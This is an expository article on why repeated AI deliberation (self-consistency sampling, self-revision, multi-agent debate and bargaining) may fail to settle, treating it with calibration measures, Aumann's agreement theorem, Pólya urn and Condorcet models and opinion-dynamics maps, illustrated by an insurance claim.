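# When AI deliberation does not settle: uncertainty, failure, or a reason to defer to people

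## What it means for an AI deliberation not to settle

An AI deliberation is any repeated process in which AI systems, usually large language models, produce, compare or revise answers before someone accepts a final one. One model may answer the same question forty times, several models may criticise one another's answers, or two may negotiate a price. Engineers build such processes because repetition catches some of the mistakes in single answers. The answers often settle. When they do not, the question may be uncertain or the process may be faulty, and perhaps a person should decide.

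Suppose an insurer runs three models over a claim for water damage. Each model answers "pay" or "refuse" on its own, then reads the other models' answers and reasons and answers again. After four rounds, two models answer "pay" and the third still answers "refuse". The claims manager can follow the majority, run more rounds, add a fourth model or give the file to a human adjuster. The sensible choice depends on why the models disagree, which she can't tell from the three answers alone. The file may lack evidence of when the pipe began to leak. The third model may have misread a date in the first round and repeated the error since. Or the facts may be clear, and the models may differ over how lenient an insurer should be with a customer who reported late.

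### Four kinds of process

Self-consistency means sampling one model many times on the same question and taking the most common answer. The confidence in an answer is the share of samples that gave it, as *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) sets out, so 28 votes for "pay" in 40 samples give a confidence of 0.7. Each sample is generated independently, so this process fails to settle only if the leading answer stays near an even share or changes as more samples come in. Both are more likely to appear by chance when there are few samples. With 40 samples, the standard error of an even split is about 0.08, so a vote of 22 to 18 is no evidence of a lean either way.

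In self-revision, a model repeatedly receives its earlier answer with a request to improve it. This continues until the model marks the answer as finished, the text stops changing, or the process reaches a limit.

In multi-agent debate, several models, or several copies of one model, work on the same question. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical protocol. In the first round, each agent (a running copy of a model with its own instructions) answers without seeing the others' answers. In later rounds, it sees the others' answers, confidence scores and explanations before answering again. The debate ends at consensus or after five rounds, and if the agents are still split, a moderator that took no part in the debate picks the answer. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141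 studies and found no widely accepted definition of multi-agent debate. Some researchers require a common final answer and others do not. In judged debates, two models argue for opposed answers and a judge decides, so disagreement between the debaters is part of the design.

Bargaining differs from all of these because the parties want different things. In the price negotiations in *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the buyer has a private maximum and the seller a private minimum. A zone of possible agreement exists only if the buyer's maximum is at least the seller's minimum. If the buyer can pay at most 90 and the seller needs at least 100, no price suits both, so the right result is to end without a deal, and *TERMS-Bench* scores an agreement as an error.

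### Settling, agreement and correctness

A deliberation has settled when it reaches a state that further rounds do not change. This is easy to check for a choice between "pay" and "refuse", but whether prose has settled depends on how small a change one ignores. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) followed GPT-5.5 as it repeatedly revised conference abstracts. Most of the edits came in the first few passes, after which the text kept changing slightly around a "soft fixed point". Deterministic decoding, which removes the randomness from text generation, reached exact fixed points sooner.

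Strictly speaking, confirming that a debate has settled requires running more rounds after the agents agree. Most systems stop at the first unanimous round and assume the agreement would last. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) tested this assumption on 651 cases in which agents had agreed in round one. The agreement survived round two in 96% of them, and stability stayed at about that level through round five.

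A debate can settle without agreement, as when three models keep answering "pay, pay, refuse" however long it continues. It can also settle on a wrong answer. *MADIAVE* (2025) sorts debates into correct convergence, incorrect convergence and no convergence. When a whole group converges on a wrong answer, the result is wrong consensus. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) attributes this to social reinforcement, in which agents conform to what the others have said and become confident in the shared mistake. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the exchange itself by comparing debates with a control in which the same agents reconsidered the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's work. Debate raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the model, so agreement among agents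 that have read each other's work is not independent confirmation.

The chance of a right answer can also settle while the answer itself keeps changing. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) describes each revision by the probability *c* that a right answer stays right and the probability *r* that a wrong answer becomes right. Over many rounds, the chance of being right approaches *r* / (1 − *c* + *r*). With *c* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.3, the limit is 0.75. At that limit the accuracy curve would be flat, but 15% of revisions would still change whether the answer is right, 7.5% from right to wrong and 7.5% from wrong to right.

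### Forms of not settling

An operator wants the process to settle on one answer, but it can fail to do so in several ways. The tables below are invented examples based on the insurance claim.

In a standing split, the agents hold different answers and keep them. The process has settled in the strict sense because its state is stable, but it has not produced a single answer.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
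|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | pay | pay | pay | pay |
| Model 2 | refuse | pay | pay | pay |
| Model 3 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Oscillation occurs when one agent or the group keeps returning to answers it had already abandoned. In the simplest case, two models repeatedly persuade each other at the same moment and so swap answers each time.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
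|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | pay | refuse | pay | refuse |
| Model 2 | refuse | pay | refuse | pay |

*HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) includes stopping rules for both patterns. Its program ends a two-model debate after two consecutive swaps or two consecutive rounds of unchanged disagreement, then passes the question to additional models for a vote. Published labels do not always distinguish the patterns. Pitre and colleagues, for example, use "oscillating consensus" both for groups that switch back and forth and for groups that remain split.

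Wandering is continued change without return to earlier answers. It is easiest to produce with one model and an open-ended task.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | pay in full | pay less the excess | pay for repairs only | pay half, pending a survey |

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts (the standing instructions a model reads before any conversation) and decide when to stop. Two Claude models declared themselves finished in every run. GPT-4o did so in only one run of nine, and when Stroganov extended another of its runs past the usual limit of 20, it was still elaborating at version 101. Answer format also matters. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that open-ended answers drifted in meaning over repeated revisions, while multiple-choice answers stayed the same, even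 when they were wrong.

Agents can also keep changing their positions without settling. In one bargaining log from *Sharing the Road* (2026), a study of automated vehicles negotiating in traffic, the agents adjusted their bids over five rounds, but the bids were jointly infeasible in every round. A fallback rule then determined the allocation.

Finally, the budget may run out, or an agent may give no answer at all.

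| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | pay | refuse | refuse | not run |
| Model 2 | refuse | refuse | pay | not run |
| Model 3 | pay | no answer | no answer | not run |

Three rounds are too few to tell whether this group would have agreed, split or gone in circles. The missing answers are also ambiguous. Pitre and colleagues found at least one missing answer in 46.3% of their debates. For about 53% of the missing answers, the agent gave reasoning but did not commit to an answer, which looks like doubt. Another 37% were blank, which may just be a fault in generating the text. An agent that gave no answer in one round also gave none in the next 89.3% of the time on medical questions, compared with 25% on financial questions.

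### How much the signal is worth

If the insurer wants to use failure to settle as a warning, it can judge how good the warning is by three measures familiar from medical testing.

A system is calibrated when its confidence, stated or implied, matches how often it is right. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* gives the standard example, in which 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the event. For self-consistency, calibration would mean that answers with 70% of the votes are right 70% of the time.

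Discrimination is how well a signal ranks wrong answers above right ones. It can be measured by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer carries a stronger warning than a randomly chosen right one. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* explains that an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance and that discrimination improves as the value approaches 1. A signal can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated, as *Calibration* points out for risk scores that are too high for everybody. Similarly, subtracting twenty points from every score in a calibrated set would make the scores too low without changing their ranking.

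For a yes-or-no signal the most useful figure is the likelihood ratio:

P(not settling | wrong) / P(not settling | right)

Here "wrong" refers to the answer the system would give if forced, such as the majority's. Multiplying the prior odds of error by the ratio gives the odds after seeing the signal. Suppose the forced answer is wrong in 20% of claims, so the prior odds of error are 1 to 4. If 60% of the wrong cases and 20% of the right ones fail to settle, the ratio is 3, the odds become 3 to 4, and the chance of error on an unsettled claim is 43%. If wrong and right cases fail to settle equally often, the ratio is 1 and the chance of error stays at 20%. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* calls a test with a ratio of 1 uninformative. Real ratios can be modest. The figures from Pitre and colleagues give a ratio of about 1.5 for debates that needed more than one round.

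A good ratio can still leave most errors undetected. If 6% of wrong cases and 2% of right ones fail to settle, the ratio is again 3, but 94% of the wrong cases settle without warning. The error rate among settled claims would then be 19.3%, barely below the insurer's original 20%.

### What the uncertainty can be about

Even a signal that tracks error well does not identify the kind of uncertainty behind it. Researchers usually separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or from ambiguity in the question. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) contrast an ambiguous question, "Who won the championship in 2024?", with a clear question about an obscure fact. Ambiguity calls for a clarifying question, while missing knowledge calls for a search or a better model.

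A model's answers are a poor guide to whether a question is ambiguous. Nahum and colleagues point out that "the tallest building in the world" can mean the one with the highest tip or the one with the highest occupied floor. Both readings may lead to the same building, so the answers agree and the ambiguity stays hidden. A model can also give different answers when a question is reworded without changing its meaning, which makes a clear question look ambiguous. A debate might therefore settle even though the question is ambiguous, or fail to settle even though it is clear.

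The distinction is less firm than it sounds. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that popular definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. Their example amounts to a learner who has worked out that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. Definitions that measure disagreement between the remaining hypotheses put the learner's epistemic uncertainty at a maximum, while definitions that count the remaining hypotheses put it close to zero. The boundary also moves once a system can ask questions, because an ambiguity that looked irreducible disappears when the user explains what they meant. In practice it may be more useful to ask what would end the disagreement. For the water claim, that could be a plumber's report or a ruling on what the policy means by "sudden".

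Value disagreement is what remains when the parties agree on the facts but weigh considerations differently. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) used political and social questions because they have no reference answer to converge to, so agreement or disagreement has to come from the exchange. Without a reference answer, there is also no error rate to track, and the likelihood ratio has no meaning. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) list possible causes of a split among agents moderating online content: competing values, gaps in knowledge, missing context, sensitivity to the prompt, and random variation. The distribution of answers cannot distinguish these causes, so they also compare the agents' written reasons. They treat similar reasons with opposite verdicts as a possible sign of a conflict of values and use it to route cases to people, but they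 do not claim that it identifies the cause.

### Three readings as testable claims

When a question has a right answer, a failure to settle is genuine if it varies with the chance of error given the evidence, and not with the prompt or the protocol. This definition lets us test each interpretation of an unsettled deliberation against evidence.

On the **calibrated uncertainty** reading, error rates are higher when deliberation fails to settle, and the difference is measurable and stable across question sets and prompt wordings. *The Value of Variance* (2026) applies this idea by treating an agent's changes of stance and the entropy of the final consensus (how evenly the answers are spread) as signs that a debate is going wrong. A likelihood ratio near 1 would refute this reading, as would a ratio that changes sharply whenever someone edits the prompt.

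If a deadlock reflects a failure of the process, the outcome should change when only the protocol changes, or the group should have had a right answer and lost it. In *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), agents failed to produce a majority answer on 0.4% of 500 questions before debate and on 15.2% after one standard round. When agents had to state a reason for the answer they adopted, the rate after the round was 0.4%. The questions were the same, so the standard debate must have caused most of the deadlock. A protocol can also produce agreement. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) had seven models judge whether computer code was correct, and one round of debate raised unanimity from 39.5% to 95.2%. Prompting the models to look again, without any contact with their peers, reproduced 79.6% of that increase. Pitre and colleagues found that in 13.5% of debates, the group overrode a minority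 that had been right at the start and finished with a wrong answer.

Sensitivity to the protocol is not conclusive on its own, because close questions are where a small change in protocol is most likely to change the outcome. A better test is whether the same questions fail to settle under different protocols. If they do, ranking questions by how often they fail to settle is informative even where the raw failure rate is not.

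When AI deliberation does not settle, the system can defer, which means passing the case to a person instead of acting on its own answer. Deferral is justified only if people do better on these particular cases, and by enough to outweigh the time they spend and the delay. A high likelihood ratio does not establish this, since people may also do badly on the cases that divide models. Human review is also only one option. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) proposes that a report of no consensus should recommend a stronger model, human review or more agents. When the split is over values, doing better means that someone with the authority to set the priorities has set them, not that the answer is right more often.

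These readings can all be true at once. The insurer's file may lack the date of the leak, the third model may also have misread a page, and an adjuster who calls the plumber may be able to fix both problems in ten minutes.

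## Probability theory of agreement and disagreement

### Ideal reasoners

Robert Aumann proved in "Agreeing to Disagree" (1976) that two perfectly rational people, who update by Bayes' rule, cannot assign different probabilities to the same event if two premises are true. A lasting disagreement between them therefore means that at least one premise is false. The first premise is a common prior, which means that they would assign the same probabilities given the same information. The second is common knowledge of their current probabilities, or posteriors: each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

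To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that one assessor puts the chance of a covered leak at 0.4. Then that assessor's information gives 0.4 in every situation the two assessors jointly still regard as possible, so the average over those situations is 0.4. By the same argument, the second assessor's figure equals the average over the same situations with the same prior, so the two figures are equal.

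Aumann did not explain how two people would come to have such common knowledge, but John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis did in "We Can't Disagree Forever" (1982). If there are finitely many possibilities and the two people take turns announcing their current probabilities, they reach the same probability after finitely many steps. An announcement can rule out some possibilities for anyone listening, but this can happen only finitely many times. Once each person has spoken without ruling out anything further, both probabilities are common knowledge, so they are equal by Aumann's theorem.

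In a standard example, recast here as an insurance claim, a leak could have begun on any of nine equally likely days. The policy covers the leak only if it began on day 3 or 4, and it began on day 1. Assessor A can tell from a record whether the leak began in days 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Assessor B can tell from another record whether it began in days 1–4, in days 5–8 or on day 9. Each knows what kind of record the other has, but not what is in it.

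| Message | Speaker | Stated chance of cover | What anyone listening can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1/3 | not days 7–9 |
| 2 | B | 1/2 | one of days 1–4 |
| 3 | A | 1/3 | not day 4 |
| 4 | B | 1/3 | nothing new |

Although A might look obstinate for repeating the earlier figure in message 3, the repetition lets B rule out day 4. If the leak had begun that day, A would have known from message 2 and announced certainty. B therefore revises its own figure. A transcript that stopped after three messages would show a disagreement that was about to end.

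Scott Aaronson asked how long such conversations take in "The Complexity of Agreement" (2005). Two reasoners can come within ε of each other with high probability by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. While they still differ by more than ε, each exchange makes their estimates more accurate by an amount on the order of ε², and accuracy has a maximum, which limits the number of such exchanges. For a gap of 0.1, they need on the order of a hundred short messages in the worst case, so a five-round debate could be too short even for ideal reasoners. Aaronson also showed that agents with limited computing power can imitate the procedure, but the time they need is exponential in 1/ε⁶.

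If supposedly ideal reasoners still disagree after a long enough exchange, at least one premise has failed. They may have had different priors, or one of them may have updated badly, reported dishonestly or misunderstood how the other forms a judgment. Language models do not obviously satisfy any of the premises, so their disagreements should not be surprising.

Disagreement does not measure uncertainty, because two agents can agree completely while both are completely uncertain. Suppose A sees the result of one fair coin toss, B sees the result of another, and each estimates the probability that the coins match. Both say 50%, so they agree at once and learn nothing from each other's estimates, although their two observations together would settle the question. If they must instead answer "match" or "no match" and each picks at random, they will give different answers half the time while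 still agreeing about the probability.

### Debate as an urn

The best-known mathematical model of multi-agent debate, from *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), includes that gap between a probability and a stated answer. Each agent keeps a positive weight for every possible answer. For example, an agent might give a weight of 3 to "pay", which is right, and 2 to "refuse".

1. The agent draws a set of answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over such sets. Here it centres on 0.6 and 0.4, and it narrows as the weights grow.
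2. The agent draws its answer from those probabilities. Over both draws, the chance of "pay" is its share of the weight, 3/5. Choi and colleagues call this share the agent's belief.
3. The agent sees its neighbours' answers, counts its own among them, and adds 1 to the weight of an answer for each time it appears. If four of five agents answered "pay", the weights become 7 and 3 and the belief rises to 0.7.

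Across many debates, however, the rises and falls cancel. Let *p* be the belief in the right answer, *S* the total weight and *n* the number of answers the agent sees. If the neighbours' beliefs average *p*, the expected number of right answers is *np*, and the expected new belief is

(*pS* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The condition on the neighbours holds when identical agents all see one another, and also when each agent rereads only its own answers. It can fail when agents are arranged in a line or a ring and see only those beside them. If agents start with different beliefs, the group's pooled belief is still a martingale, provided that all agents see one another and start with the same total weight.

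When an ideal reasoner receives real evidence, its belief in the true answer rises on average. In the model, an agent's belief in the true answer does not rise on average, because its neighbours' answers are random draws from a belief it already holds. An ideal reasoner would ignore those answers, but the agents treat them as new evidence.

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, studied a panel of three copies of one model that checked claims against supplied evidence. Here too, second-round arguments added little that was new in meaning, although verdicts still changed.

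The simplest case of the model, in which one agent rereads its own answers and there are two options with a weight of 1 on each, is known as Pólya's urn. An urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. After two draws, the urn holds one, two or three red balls, each with probability 1/3. After *n* draws, every number of red balls from 1 to *n* + 1 is equally likely. The share of red balls always settles on a value, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

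Every run of the urn converges, to a proportion that depends on the luck of the early draws. If red stands for the right answer, one run in ten ends with more than 90% red and one in ten with less than 10%. Settling has probability 1 in both kinds of run, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and settling alone is no evidence that the answer is right.

As in repeated self-revision, the chance of a right answer can settle while the answers keep changing. Five answers drawn from an urn whose proportions settled long ago are unanimous only a third of the time, and half of those unanimous answers are wrong. Real groups conform far more than the urn model predicts. Models in which agents average their opinions, or ignore opinions far from their own, also behave differently from the urn.

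A martingale preserves average belief, but it can still make a majority vote less reliable. Suppose the urn starts with three balls of the right colour and two of the wrong one. If 101 voters each drew independently from this starting mix, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. If the urn instead runs until its proportions settle, the right colour ends up ahead only 69% of the time, because early wrong draws make later ones more likely.

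Choi and colleagues tested the martingale prediction on five-agent debates. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, the agents' mean accuracy over five rounds stayed at 80% on medical questions and rose from 82% to 83% on commonsense questions, but fell steadily from 49% to 40% on formal logic. The urn model is a fair first approximation, but it can miss a real drift in accuracy, such as the decline on formal logic.

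### When debate should help

Debate can do better than the urn only if right answers shift beliefs more than wrong ones do. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) achieves this by having agents state a confidence with each answer and add that amount, instead of 1, to the answer's weight. Suppose the starting weights are 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one. Three right answers at confidence 0.8 and two wrong ones at 0.4 then raise belief in the right answer from 0.60 to 0.66, while plain counting would have left it unchanged. By their theorem, belief in the right answer drifts upward whenever confidence correlates positively with correctness.

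The theorem is slightly too strong, because the proof treats the average of a ratio as a ratio of averages. Suppose a lone agent starts with a weight of 0.5 on each of two answers. When it answers correctly, its confidence is 1 or 0.01, equally often, and when it answers wrongly, its confidence is always 0.45. Its average confidence is higher for right answers, yet its expected belief in the right answer falls from 0.5 to about 0.49. The conclusion holds if confidence also varies reasonably little. In practice, the correlation between confidence and correctness is the harder condition to meet, and Zhu and colleagues trained their models to state confidence that matched their accuracy and to use the confidence of others.

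They also propose starting the debate from a more varied set of answers, by sampling ten and keeping the five that differ most from each other. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of debates in which at least one agent started with the right answer from 79% to 91%. The starting answers improve, but the debate that follows is still a martingale. The proof assumes that more distinct answers make success more likely, which may not be true for an easy question where the extra answers are all wrong.

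A different source of drift is each agent's own criticism of what it reads. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add a "private critique" to the weights alongside the count of peers' answers. Let δ be the extra weight the critique puts on the right answer, beyond what the agent's present belief would have put there. The expected belief then changes by

δ / (*S* + *C*)

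in each round, where *C* is the weight added per round. They train a model on pairs of its own conflicting solutions to make δ positive. An untrained critic may have a negative δ, which would produce a decline like the one on formal logic.

Even a good critic helps less with each round. With *S* = 5, *C* = 6 and a steady δ of 0.2, belief rises by 0.018 in the first round, 0.012 in the second and 0.009 in the third, because the same critique has to shift more accumulated weight each time. The agents also become more alike as they read the same material, which makes the final vote less valuable. Liu and colleagues use both effects to explain why debates often improve early and then stall or get worse.

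A competing theorem comes from Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*. They prove, under their assumptions, that the outcome of a debate is more accurate than a majority vote on the first-round answers. In their model, every task has a true "concept", meaning the right way to understand it, and agents use one another's responses to infer which concept applies. The main assumptions are these:

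- The true concept predicts right answers better than any other concept does, and makes the task itself more probable.
- No agent rules out the true concept in advance.
- Once the concept is fixed, the agents' responses are independent of one another.
- At least one first-round response fits the true concept better than any other concept.

The last item, a correct "seed", can outweigh a majority because agents weigh responses by how strongly they favour one concept over another. Suppose one response is eight times as likely under the true concept as under a rival, while two others are each twice as likely under the rival. The combined evidence favours the true concept by 8 to 4, although the rival would win a vote by 2 to 1.

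The two theorems differ in what they assume an agent gets from a peer. Choi and colleagues treat a peer's response as one more count drawn from a belief the agents already share, while Hu and colleagues treat it as an independent clue whose strength the agent reading it judges correctly. The second model fails if wrong reasoning is just as persuasive as right reasoning, or if agents repeat one another, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge would break the independence assumption. In their experiments, debate beat voting by 82% to 78% for Gemini 2.0 Flash on LLMBar, which tests how well models judge whether answers follow instructions, but lost by 74% to 82% for Llama 3.1 8B on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench.

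Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, regard the theorems as compatible descriptions of two regimes, one neutral and one corrective. This is mathematically correct, but an operator still needs to know which regime a given debate is in, and neither theorem provides a test. Yoa and colleagues start a debate only when a lead agent's word-by-word probabilities are low, and they assume that a correct seed will then turn up often enough.

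### Dissent among independent advisers

If the result depends largely on the first-round vote, it matters what a divided vote means. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 covers the ideal case, in which independent advisers each answer a two-way question correctly with the same probability above one half. As the number of advisers grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches one.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that as more independent advisers who are each right more often than not are added, disagreement among them approaches certainty, as does the majority being right. With five advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 83.7% of the time, and at least one adviser dissents 83.0% of the time.

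| Split | How often | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17% | 99% |
| 4–1 | 39% | 93% |
| 3–2 | 44% | 70% |

In this model, dissent alone is a poor warning, since it raises the chance that the majority is wrong only from 16.3% to 19.4%. The margin is more useful. The odds that the majority is right equal a single adviser's odds of being right raised to the power of the margin, whatever the size of the panel. A 3–2 majority is therefore exactly as reliable as one adviser, and an 8–6 majority is right 84.5% of the time.

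Sasahara and colleagues define "visible dissent" as at least two votes on each side, which happens 44.1% of the time in the five-adviser panel. They then compare how quickly visible dissent and a correct majority approach certainty as the panel grows. If each adviser has accuracy *p*, adding one adviser to a large panel multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by about 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)) and the chance of a panel without visible dissent by about *p*. The two factors are equal at *p* = 0.8.

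If each adviser's accuracy is below 0.8, visible dissent becomes more likely than a correct majority once the panel is large enough. This takes 14 advisers at an accuracy of 0.7 and 6 at 0.6. At 0.8 or above it never happens, but dissent is still common. With twenty advisers at an accuracy of 0.9, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet there is visible dissent 61% of the time. Majority voting does not break down at 0.8, because a divided panel can still have a correct majority.

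Dissent is informative in practice because questions differ in difficulty. If fourteen advisers each have an accuracy of 0.7 on every question, their majority is wrong 6.2% of the time overall and 6.6% of the time when they visibly split, so a split is almost no evidence of an error. If instead half the questions are hard, with an accuracy of 0.51, and half are easy, with an accuracy of 0.89, the average is still 0.7. But the majority is now wrong in about 32% of visible splits and about 0.1% of other cases, because the splits occur mostly on hard questions.

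The size of a split cannot show which side is right. The distribution of splits is the same for advisers who are right 70% of the time as for advisers who are right 30% of the time. This matters for self-consistency, whose samples are independent draws. A vote of 28 to 12 could come from a model that usually gets the question right or from one that usually gets it wrong, and in the second case drawing more samples makes a wrong majority more likely.

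### When errors are correlated

Models that share training data or ancestry tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose again that five advisers are each right 70% of the time, but that half the time a shared influence makes them all give the same answer, which is also right 70% of the time.

| | Independent | Shared answer half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 83.7% | 76.8% |
| At least one dissenter | 83.0% | 41.5% |
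| All five wrong | 0.2% | 15.1% |
| Majority right when unanimous | 98.6% | 74.2% |
| Majority right when divided | 80.6% | 80.6% |

Dissent is now half as common, and a divided panel is now more likely to be right than a unanimous one, because panels divide only when the shared influence is absent. If an insurer sent an adjuster only the claims that divided the panel, the adjuster would miss the unanimous decisions, which are more likely to be wrong.

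Real correlation is usually partial. In simulations by Sasahara and colleagues with fourteen advisers, each correct with probability 0.7, moderate correlation lowered the rate of visible dissent from 95% to 63% and raised the rate at which all fourteen were wrong from one in twenty million to one in 66. Sasahara and colleagues also show that correlation can make splits more common, by constructing a four-adviser panel with positively correlated answers that splits more often than independent advisers would.

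Liu and colleagues express the loss from correlated votes as an effective number of voters, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation. Five advisers with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Sasahara and colleagues cite an audit in which nine leading models, used as judges, were equivalent to about two independent votes. They suggest checking for shared errors by comparing how often a panel splits with how often independent advisers of the same accuracy would. Fewer splits than expected point to shared errors only after accounting for easy questions and unequal advisers, which can also lower the split rate.

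## Dynamical systems: why a process can fail to settle

### Repeated maps

Whether a deliberation settles depends on the rule by which the agents revise their answers, as well as on the evidence. Mathematicians study such rules as dynamical systems. A dynamical system has a state and a rule *F* that turns the present state into the next one:

x(t+1) = F(x(t))

In a debate, the state is everything the agents will read before they answer again. *F* includes the models, their instructions, their speaking order and how much of the transcript they keep.

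A fixed point is a state that *F* leaves unchanged. A cycle is a set of states that *F* visits in the same order forever. The basin of attraction of a fixed point or cycle is the set of starting states that lead to it. If three agents each adopt the majority's answer, the process has two fixed points, unanimous "pay" and unanimous "refuse", and the first-round majority determines which one the group reaches. Every run settles, as with Pólya's urn, so we learn nothing from the mere fact that a run settled.

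A chaotic process never repeats itself, and tiny differences at the start grow until they change the outcome. A textbook example is x(t+1) = 4x(t)(1 − x(t)). An agent using this process might answer "pay" whenever *x* is above 0.5 and "refuse" otherwise. After eight rounds, a start at 0.300 gives 0.45, so the agent answers "refuse", while a start at 0.301 gives 0.72, so it answers "pay".

Language models usually add randomness each time they generate text, so *F* is, strictly speaking, a random map, and the answers may never stop changing.

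| Behaviour | Answer log | A second run from the same start |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | changes at first, then one state for good | ends in the same state |
| Cycle | a repeating pattern, such as pay, refuse, pay, refuse | repeats the same pattern |
| Several basins | stops changing | ends in the same state, but another start may end elsewhere |
| Chaos | changes without a repeating pattern | is identical, unless something tiny differs |
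| Persistent noise | changes without a repeating pattern | gives a different sequence |

In a short log, random answers can look like a cycle. A model that picks between two answers at random will alternate perfectly for four rounds one time in eight, but for ten rounds only one time in 512.

The number of possible states also limits how long a process can go without repeating one. Three agents with two possible answers each have eight joint states. If their next answers depend only on their current ones, without randomness, they must repeat a state by the ninth round and then either cycle or stay fixed. If they do neither, something else must be affecting their answers, such as random sampling or a growing transcript.

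### Averaging

In the model that the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974, each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the group's opinions, its own included:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Agent *i* gives agent *j* the weight wᵢⱼ. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1. Here an opinion is the probability that a claim is covered.

Suppose two agents start with opinions of 1 and 0. If each adopts the other's opinion every round, they swap forever. If each instead keeps a weight of 0.1 on its own opinion, the gap between them shrinks to 0.8 of its previous size each round, and both converge to 0.5. The evidence is the same in both cases, and only the update rule differs.

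| Weight on own opinion | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | none |
| 0.1 | 1, 0 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.82, 0.18 | 0.24, 0.76 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1, 0 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.82, 0.18 | 0.76, 0.24 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A log that recorded only "pay" or "refuse" would hide this convergence. The gap between the two agents shrinks equally fast with a weight of 0.1 or 0.9, taking 21 rounds to fall below 0.01. But at 0.1 the agents change sides every round, so the log shows an oscillation, while at 0.9 they never change sides, so it shows a constant disagreement. Recording each agent's confidence would reveal the convergence much sooner.

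Timing can also decide the result. The two agents that swap positions forever when they move together will agree within one round if they take turns. If the agent at 1 goes first, it moves to 0, and the other agent sees this and stays at 0. They would agree on 1 if the other agent went first.

Larger groups follow a similar pattern. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), opinions always converge if every agent gives some weight to its own opinion. They converge to agreement if at least one agent can also influence all the others, directly or through intermediaries.

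The value they agree on depends on which opinions each agent can see. In one of the tutorial's examples, three agents sit in a line and each averages the opinions it can see, including its own. The middle agent sees everyone, and its starting opinion has a weight of 3/7 in the final consensus, against 2/7 for each of the others. If it starts at 0 and the others start at 1, the group settles at 0.57, compared with a plain average of 0.67.

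### Thresholds and stubborn agents

Because averaging leads so readily to agreement, the psychologist Robert Abelson asked in the 1960s what assumptions would produce lasting division instead. One possible assumption is that agents ignore opinions too far from their own. In the bounded-confidence model of Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause (2002), each agent moves to the plain average of all opinions within a fixed distance of its own.

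Suppose four agents start at 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. With a threshold of 0.3, the lower two average to 0.1 and the upper two to 0.9. The camps are now 0.8 apart, so neither listens to the other and nothing changes again. With a threshold of 0.7, the middle agents can hear each other and draw the rest in:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Round 1 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
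| Round 2 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Round 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

This starting group splits permanently into the two camps at any threshold from 0.2 up to just below 0.6 and reaches consensus at any threshold of 0.6 or more, so raising the threshold from 0.59 to 0.60 is enough to change the outcome. *Equivalent bounded confidence processes* (2025) discusses a conjecture that, for every starting group, the possible thresholds divide into finitely many ranges, and opinions evolve identically at every threshold within a range.

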